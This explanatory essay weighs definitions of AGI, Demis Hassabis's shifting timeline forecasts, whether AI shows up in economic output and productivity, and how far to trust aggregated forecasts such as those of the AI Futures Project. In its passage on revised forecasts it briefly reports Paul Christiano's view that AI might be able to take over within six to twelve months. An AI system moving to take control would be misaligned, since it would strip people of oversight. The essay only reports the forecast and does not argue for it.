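Whether such a mixed record amounts to general intelligence depends on the definition. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale instead of a single threshold and separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks, and the paper puts the chatbots of 2023 at that level. A "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult on most such tasks, and higher levels require matching the top 10% and the top 1%. The tasks include learning new skills, which matters for models that stop learning when their training ends.

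*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult, and scores models against that definition. The test has ten equally weighted parts, taken from a widely used theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. The test gives no credit for abilities beyond those of a well-educated adult, so a model with full marks for mathematics would not raise its score by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

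Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights. A model that cannot store any new memory loses only ten points, yet that failing would affect almost everything it did over a long period. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes how the parts combine, so that strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in another. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

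AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score on one part. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest parts. A model with full marks on nine parts and 10% on the last has an ordinary average of 91%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is 79% for this model. When p is −1, the result is 53%. If the last score were zero, the geometric mean would be zero too. So the same test results could put a model close to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on p. The choice of p depends on how far one ability can substitute for another.

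*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out that the test excludes autonomous agency, the ability to pursue a goal without prompting. An AI could therefore score 100% and still be unable to run a long project.

Hassabis's "Einstein test" is much more demanding. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes it as giving an AI only the science known before 1901 and asking it to derive, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. In Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, the cut-off is 1911 and the goal is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis may have used both versions.

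The two versions differ in difficulty. The later cut-off would give the machine the starting points of general relativity, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. The earlier cut-off would exclude measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902, which Einstein used in his 1905 paper on light.

Either version would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1901 than modern models train on, so a model might fail only for lack of data. It might also pass because later physics had leaked into its training text, and the argument over Navier–Stokes shows how hard it is to settle where an idea came from. The test is also a strange measure of human-level ability, because every physicist alive in 1905 except Einstein would have failed it. It makes more sense as a test of one part of Hassabis's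 definition, the creativity of the greatest scientists.

| Bar | Do the best systems of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| "Emerging" AGI in *Levels of AGI* | Yes, and so did the chatbots of 2023 |
| "Competent" AGI in *Levels of AGI* | Disputable: far above it in mathematics, doubtful in open-ended work |
| 100% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues | No, if they still cannot store long-term memories |
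| All human cognitive abilities | No, according to Hassabis |
| Einstein test | Nobody has announced a pass |

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that humanity had entered the era of AGI, according to 程. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By the company's figures for October 2026, its agents finished fewer than half of its researchers' two- to four-hour assignments unaided, which makes it hard to accept that they meet that definition. Brockman may have been speaking as loosely as Hassabis, without meaning that AGI had already been reached.

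Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that he thought AGI had arrived. He added that thousands of agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia by themselves. His standard for AGI evidently didn't require AI to be able to do his job.

Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, takes the opposing view. In February 2026, he responded to an article that dismissed hallucination (stating invented facts), lack of autonomy and lack of a body as irrelevant to general intelligence. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), Legg noted that a system far above human level on some measures should not necessarily count as AGI if it still failed at tasks that seem trivial. On this view, success at mathematics, however great, cannot make up for such failures.

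Hassabis and Brockman were judging the same generation of models in the autumn of 2026, but Brockman spoke of AGI in the present tense while Hassabis put it two or three years away. Much of that difference could come from their definitions. A forecast of AGI by 2030 has already come true by the lowest standard in the table, while by the highest it means that AI will match one of the greatest physicists in history.

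### The abilities Hassabis says are missing

In October, Hassabis stressed original thought as well as continual learning and an understanding of the physical world. According to 程, he regards pursuing higher scores on fixed benchmarks as optimising for narrow tasks, which falls short of general intelligence.

People who expect AGI soon reply that AI has closed such gaps before after critics pointed them out, and there are good examples of this. GPT-4 was poor at mathematics in 2023, and three years later AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Within a year, models went from "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations to around it. Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the decision theory questions in the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

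This reply is strongest for gaps that can be turned into a test. Once a good test exists, companies can see which changes improve results and train for it, and mathematics had some of the best tests. Evaluation design and philosophical argument are more informative cases because they have no answer key, and the gap in both has narrowed but not closed.

Continual learning is a harder case. Reynolds wrote in 2025 that many models could not retain new information between sessions. They compensated by reading very long documents or searching outside records. That may be enough for many jobs, since people also keep notes. But an employee who has spent a year with a difficult client knows things that are hard to write down, and a model that retains nothing between sessions would have to recover them from the file. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, GPT-5's total was about twice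 GPT-4's, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories, so those results show no upward trend in that ability that could be extended to 2030.

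## Whether a sudden change shows in the economy

Even if an AI gained every ability on Hassabis's list, hospitals, factories and offices would still have to adopt it, so capability can rise steeply for years while output and jobs change slowly. In 2026, AI barely shows up in GDP. In McDowell's transcript of the Stanford conversation, Hassabis complained that the economists he talks to are "pretty skeptical" and ask where AI appears in the GDP figures.

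### The output test in late 2026

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. The US economy is growing much more slowly than that. Even at 4% a year, which is fast for a rich country, output would take almost 18 years to double (ln 2 / ln 1.04 ≈ 17.7).

This doesn't rule out a later takeoff, because the test is which doubling comes first, and neither has happened. Ordinary growth in 2026 is compatible with a slow takeoff that begins in 2028, a fast takeoff, or no takeoff. But it means that a slow takeoff by 2030 would require growth to accelerate sharply. For output to double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, a growth rate of 4% would have to rise by about 75% every year, to 7%, 12%, 21% and then 37%. If growth stayed at 4% through 2028, the economy would have to grow by 36%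 in both 2029 and 2030.

Output also lags because a new industry starts small. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $105 billion a year in August 2026, is roughly a thousandth of world output. If it tripled every year and every extra dollar were new output, it would add about 0.2% to the world economy in the first year, 0.6% in the second, 1.7% in the third and 5% in the fourth, which ends in August 2030. An industry could grow this fast and hardly affect world growth until 2029. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts similarly found that the gains from steam power came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy, according to the IMF (2025).

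Some recent US growth has come from building AI infrastructure rather than from using AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever does useful work with it. Productivity is a better sign of whether AI is helping people produce more. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour had risen 2.1% from a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI may have contributed to that growth, but productivity did not surge.

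### Invention, products, adoption and reorganization

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predicted this combination of fast invention and slow effects. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new ability has to pass through four stages that each have their own speed:

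1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. This can happen quickly.
2. Companies turn the method into products. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.
3. People adopt the products and learn to use them well. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.
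4. Organizations change their structure, and governments change laws, to suit the technology.

Medicine shows why the second stage can be slow. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in the test data but didn't help predict new cases.

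In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined a demonstration in which Google's agents built an operating system for under $1,000. Google had advertised a single prompt, but it ran to many thousands of lines. Google released neither the code nor the logs, and it did not report checking whether the agents had copied existing operating systems, which are common student projects. The reviewers still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck, but a company deciding whether to rely on such agents would need to know much more.

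In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. So neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should by itself change anyone's mind about their theory. They also predicted that the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025, which will be easy to check. They admitted that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

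Their position on recursive self-improvement has since become more cautious. The 2025 guide maintained that the theory would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the theory "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of one. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization to study what holds back AI's effects. They also called for evidence on the prospects of self-improvement, but still expected human and organizational change to set the pace.

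The theory makes an exception for misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI. A model that finds software flaws can help a criminal the day it comes out, while a hospital may take years to redesign its work around the same model. Some of AI's harms could therefore reach the economy well before most of its benefits.

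### How electricity changed factories

The electric motor is the standard precedent for a long delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1900, about two decades after the light bulb. The productivity gains took about forty years to appear.

The productivity gains came quickly once they began. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) measured how much American manufacturers produced relative to the labour and capital they used. This ratio grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

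Factories built for steam or water power had heavy overhead shafts that carried power from a central engine to the machines. At first, owners often just added electric motors to turn sections of these shafts. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings, and repair one department without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, which was not profitable while the old one still worked.

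The surge had other causes besides better motors. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper after 1914. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had new reasons to use labour efficiently just as they became able to do so. The forty-year delay is therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take. Office procedures are also easier to replace than brick buildings, although laws and professional habits can last as long as buildings do.

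Electrification fits "gradually, then suddenly" better than most technologies do, but it would not have come close to passing the output test, which requires output to double in four years. In the 1920s, during the most sudden phase of electrification, the productivity of the whole private economy, on the same kind of measure, rose by about 22% in ten years.

### More code, but not many more releases

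AI has had its best chance to raise output in software, because programmers took it up early and a computer can test much of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would be using AI privately. It also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, to check that the method did not produce false gains.

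The table shows how much developers produced after adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone, compared with developers who had adopted none of these.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
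| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, probably because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other.

A simple version of their model has one stage of AI work, A, and one of human work, H, with equal weights:

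output = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). If A and H both start at 1, so does output. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and making A infinite raises it by only 26%. But if AI also takes over the human stage and does ten times as much work at both stages, output rises tenfold. Strong bottlenecks are therefore a reason to expect small gains now and possibly very large ones once AI can do the remaining human work, so they do not guarantee decades of slow change.

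Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also studied four large app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. More of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and the data don't show which. The research also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

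Scientists report a similar problem. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and METR has found that programmers' own estimates can be badly wrong. Google also helped to run the survey, though a company that sells AI has little reason to exaggerate the backlog.

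### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Coding agents spread much faster than electric motors did. They came into wide use in the first half of 2025, and by February 2026 an estimated 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects showed traces of them. A trace may reflect heavy use or a single experiment, and the same is true of the figure that 40% of adults used generative AI in 2024. The 16-fold rise in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue between the start of 2025 and August 2026 is stronger evidence of continued use, because customers have to keep paying.

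AI could also do some of the reorganizing itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory to make the best use of it, but an AI with all human cognitive abilities could redesign a company's procedures, write the software to connect its systems and train its staff. Kapoor and Narayanan's best reply is that much of what an organization knows is unwritten, and that greater intelligence doesn't give an AI permission to use private data or skip a drug trial. That seems right for hospitals and governments, but it is less convincing for a new company that builds its work around AI from the start and competes with older ones.

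*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, suggested that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true. That may be so, but the essay could still be correct, and the 2026 productivity figures are what Kapoor and Narayanan would have expected.

Hassabis answered the economists' question about the present with a forecast that AI would be "10 times the Industrial Revolution", and said they should start planning for it. His comparison implies that AI should not have much effect on GDP yet. James Watt's improved steam engine went on sale in 1776, at least 54 years before the gains that Crafts found. If AI is ten times as fast, the delay would be between five and six years. The gains would then begin to appear in 2028 if counted from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, or in about 2035 if counted from AGI in 2030. It is therefore reasonable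 for economists to say that AI has had little effect on output so far, and for Hassabis to say that they should prepare anyway.

### Laboratories, the public and the economy

People disagree about sudden change largely because they are looking in different places. In the laboratories, a sudden change would mean models improve much faster within months. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has doubled is the best sign of this so far, and very few people outside the company could have noticed it directly.

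Public awareness of AI can jump without a jump in capability. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's guide, hardly anyone used reasoning models until August 2025, when GPT-5 began to choose automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. This product change made AI seem to improve suddenly for many people. Capability can also jump without the public noticing, if a laboratory keeps a much stronger model to itself.

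Even a very fast change in AI would probably take years to show in the economy. In August, Axios reported on claims that the singularity had begun and pointed out that companies would still have to redesign their work and employees would have to decide when to trust AI. The economy could surge once enough of them had done so, as it did in the 1920s, but perhaps long after the advance in AI that made the surge possible.

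Hassabis's date of 2030 is for AGI, which would first exist in a laboratory, and not for the effects on wider society that he compares to the Industrial Revolution. He could be right about the date even if the growth figures for 2030 look ordinary.

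## How far to trust forecasts of AGI around 2030

In October 2026, five months after giving 2030 as the date for AGI, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He now expected AGI in two to three years, between October 2028 and October 2029. The change of about a year may reflect new evidence, or the forecast may never have had a firm basis.

### How Hassabis's date has moved

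Hassabis's forecasts of AGI have not shortened as steadily as news reports described. 程, for example, reported that he said for a long time that AGI was at least five to ten years away, shortened this to three to five years early in 2026, and then to two to three.

Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023 Demis Hassabis expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", a forecast too vague to check. In January 2025 he told Big Technology that AGI was "probably three to five years away". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, accordingly listed him among the heads of laboratories who expected AGI within five years. But in March 2025 he said five to ten years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*. In April 2026, 澎湃新闻 reported that he thought AGI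 very likely within five years and considered computing power the biggest bottleneck.

| When he spoke | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years | 2028 to early 2030 |
| March 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by April 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

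The middle of his range has moved more than three years closer since March 2025 but has hardly moved since January 2025, and the October 2026 range fits entirely inside the January one. The midpoints of the January and March forecasts are about three and a half years apart, though he gave them only two months apart. No setback in those two months seems large enough to explain the gap, so his spoken forecasts probably vary by a few years depending on how he phrases them. Kanchwala also noted that other outlets had quoted him giving longer ranges at appearances in early 2026.

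The AI Corner, a newsletter, reported that he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and still expected it to need one or two breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A 50% chance is a much weaker claim than "2030, give or take a year" suggests. And if AGI needs a breakthrough that nobody has made yet, nobody can predict when it will arrive by extrapolating from past trends.

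### Learning or drift

In some forecasts, the predicted date moves back as fast as time passes. In most years from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk said that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI have instead moved earlier. The dates he gave in March 2025 were three and a half to eight and a half years away by October 2026, but he then said two to three years.

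A forecaster whose AGI date keeps moving closer may be forecasting poorly. Someone who expects next year's evidence to bring the date forward should bring it forward today, because that expectation is already evidence. Good forecasts should therefore move in both directions, and nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If a forecaster keeps "updating nearer and nearer", either the evidence has repeatedly surprised them or they react too little to it each time.

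Hassabis has only partly explained what changed his mind. Axios attributed his May forecast to growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. In October, according to 澎湃新闻, he drew partly on work at Isomorphic Labs, his drug company, whose software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how drug molecules bind to proteins. That is impressive, but the software is a specialised system, so its progress is weak evidence of whether AI is nearing his bar for AGI. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he also compared scientific progress to systems that improve slowly at first and then leap. This is the closest he has come to "gradually, then suddenly", although he was talking about biology.

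### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and other contributors to *AI 2027*, explains its forecasts in far more detail. It dates three separate milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.
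- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

TED-AI is the closest of these to Hassabis's definition of AGI. The group's recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so their dates should be earlier than those in forecasts that allow for new laws or a pause.

AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, it considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but its median dates were later. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed its median for full automation of coding back by three to five years, mainly because the group had improved its model of AI research. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August 2026 update changed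 little.

Within a week of METR publishing its report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

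The November revision depends heavily on Lifland and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from METR's report, that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. The 1.7 figure is roughly what follows if overall progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of that doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). If AI's share is only 44%, as Tadepalli's argument about compute for experiments implies, the speed-up is about 1.36. If AI's share is 80% but overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, the speed-up is about 1.23. Either lower figure would be much less surprising given the August forecast.

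A simpler model from AI Futures Project's August update shows how strongly the dates depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. It assumes that AI speeds up coding by a factor u and that the gain, u − 1, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder needs a speed-up factor of about 20, so the wait for one is 5 × log₂(19/(u − 1)) months.

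| Speed-up of coding in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | roughly his lower bound | April 2030 |

Changing only the estimate of how much AI helps programmers today shifts the forecast date by more than two and a half years.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raised a different objection. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but many people with later forecasts doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. They expect a shortage of data from other fields to slow that step, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. This is a strong objection to the forecast for TED-AI, but it doesn't apply to the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

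### Other forecasts, and what they are forecasts of

Many published "AGI dates" describe different events, so placing them on one scale can create disagreements that don't exist or hide real ones.

| Forecast | Event | Probability or median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, earlier in 2026 | TED-AI | 12% by the end of 2027; median mid-2032 |
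| Same | Automated Coder | 27% by the end of 2027; median mid-2031 |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | One AI that passes several tests, including a physical one | 25% by 2027; median 2031 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AGI | median 2081 |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027; median 2047 |
| Same | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | median 2116 |

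The first two rows forecast the same event but differ by a factor of three to five, partly because the lower forecast predates METR's report. Its forecaster had already doubled the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to 30%.

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts. Its AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car from written instructions. A delay in robotics could push the forecast date back even if AI met Hassabis's standard for AGI, and a system could pass all those tests without being able to run a long research project.

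The last two rows come from the same survey, in which AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Yet the two medians are 69 years apart. Respondents were evidently reacting to the wording, so any single date from the survey is hard to trust. The median for "every task" has also shifted from the 2060 reported a year earlier, before most researchers had used ChatGPT. Surveys like this are still useful for showing that researchers as a group are less confident than the heads of AI companies. Both the survey and the superforecasters' estimates predate the agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how experts would judge the present evidence.

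### A record of errors in both directions

Early forecasts of human-level AI were mostly too optimistic. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. These failures show that experts can be confidently wrong about AI, but not that today's forecasts are wrong, since Simon had no general-purpose system whose progress he could measure.

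Recent forecasts of specific abilities, like Todd's for FrontierMath, have often been too cautious, but *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. By August 2026 the group put it at 70% to 90%. *AI 2027* also predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, and the gap was about seven months. However, China's government did not consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted it would.

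Forecasters have also overreacted to a few months of news. In August 2025, after GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt judged that AGI before 2029 was "substantially less likely". But between GPT-5 and the best public model of November 2026, the time horizon doubled every 4.4 to 5.3 months, depending on which estimate of GPT-5's horizon we use. That is close to the pace he had already measured, a doubling about every 4.4 months.

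Cotra revised her forecast in the opposite direction. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and she raised her guess for the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100. Judging by METR's November figure of 27 hours, her original guess was closer. In both cases, the forecaster's view of the trend changed more than the trend did.

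She had another reason to expect rapid gains, which the time horizon may not capture. People usually divide a year-long software project into parts that take a few weeks each. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign parts to others, so a team of agents might make progress on projects of almost any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

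Lifland's case shows how quickly a verdict on a forecast can change. In August 2026 he was glad he had chosen 2030 as his median for a "superhuman coder" instead of the December 2028 date his model produced, because the later date looked more accurate. Three months later he expected AI to surpass human researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027.

### Interests and shared evidence

Forecasts that AGI is near benefit the people who run AI companies by attracting investors and staff. Hassabis suspected his overconfident peers of ulterior motives, but the same suspicion applies to him, since Isomorphic Labs, which he leads, raised $2.1 billion in the month of his "foothills" speech. Commercial interest doesn't explain, however, why executives with similar interests give different dates. In January 2025, Hassabis predicted AGI in three to five years, while Dario Amodei predicted AI better than almost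 all people at almost all tasks within two to three.

Anthropic has also officially predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which will soon be easy to check. By naming a date, the company risks being proved wrong in a way it wouldn't if it had only promised AGI "soon". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged that the prediction would probably fail, but gave Anthropic some credit for making one.

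Independent forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, and short timelines make its case more urgent. Its reputation is also tied to the year 2027. In December 2025 it moved its dates later, although this invited ridicule, which is some evidence that it follows its models even when the results are inconvenient.

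Forecasters' reliance on the same evidence is a bigger problem than dishonesty. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described a wave of revised forecasts after METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, once the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, thought AI might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a somewhat under 50% chance. He thought many people were only catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier.

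All these people were reacting to the same report about one company, with most of the key evidence redacted, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, the average of ten forecasts is about as informative as 1.2 independent ones.

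The same caution applies to one forecaster who uses several methods. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and company revenue, gave nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt on one input. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admitted that its existing views might still have influenced its choices.

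### Combining the probabilities

A reader who doesn't want to borrow someone else's date can divide the forecast into parts. Take the claim that AI will meet Hassabis's bar by the end of 2031, the latest date he allowed in May. One route to it has three steps:

1. Compute and spending keep growing at close to their present rates until about 2030.
2. If they do, AI keeps improving at checkable tasks about as fast as now.
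3. If both happen, the gains carry over to all human cognitive abilities in time.

The probability of the whole route is the product of the three. The numbers below are illustrative, and no one has measured them.

| Reader | Inputs continue | Gains continue | Gains carry over | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 60% | 70% | 20% | 8% |
| Undecided | 75% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Confident | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |

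None of these readers takes an extreme view of any step, except perhaps the last, yet their totals range from unlikely to probable. The last step also has the weakest evidence, so it accounts for much of the spread. If the undecided reader changes only the chance of carry-over, to 20% or 80%, the total becomes 12% or 48%. If they change only the first step, to 60% or 90%, it becomes 24% or 36%. The bar for AGI also affects the total. A reader who would accept an AI that matches skilled adults at most mental tasks can reasonably choose a higher figure for carry-over than one who insists on the Einstein test.

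Multiplying probabilities like this can make a forecast too low, because AGI might arrive by another route, such as a new method that needs much less compute. If the undecided reader gives other routes a 10% chance of working when the main one fails, the total rises from 30% to 37% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10). The same assumption more than doubles the doubtful reader's total, from 8% to 18%.

Treating connected steps as independent is another way to get too low a figure. Suppose a reader thinks AI's help with research is equally likely to be strong, giving each of three steps a 90% chance, or weak, giving each a 50% chance. Each step then has a 70% chance on its own, and 0.7³ is 34%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³, which is 43%, because success at the early steps suggests that AI's help is strong and the later steps are more likely to succeed.

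Hassabis's October forecast needs a separate calculation because its deadline is two years earlier. Compute growth is more likely to last until October 2029 than until the end of 2031, but the gains have less time to spread. If the undecided reader raises the first figure to 90%, leaves the second at 80% and lowers the third to 30%, the chance of AGI by this route is about 22%.
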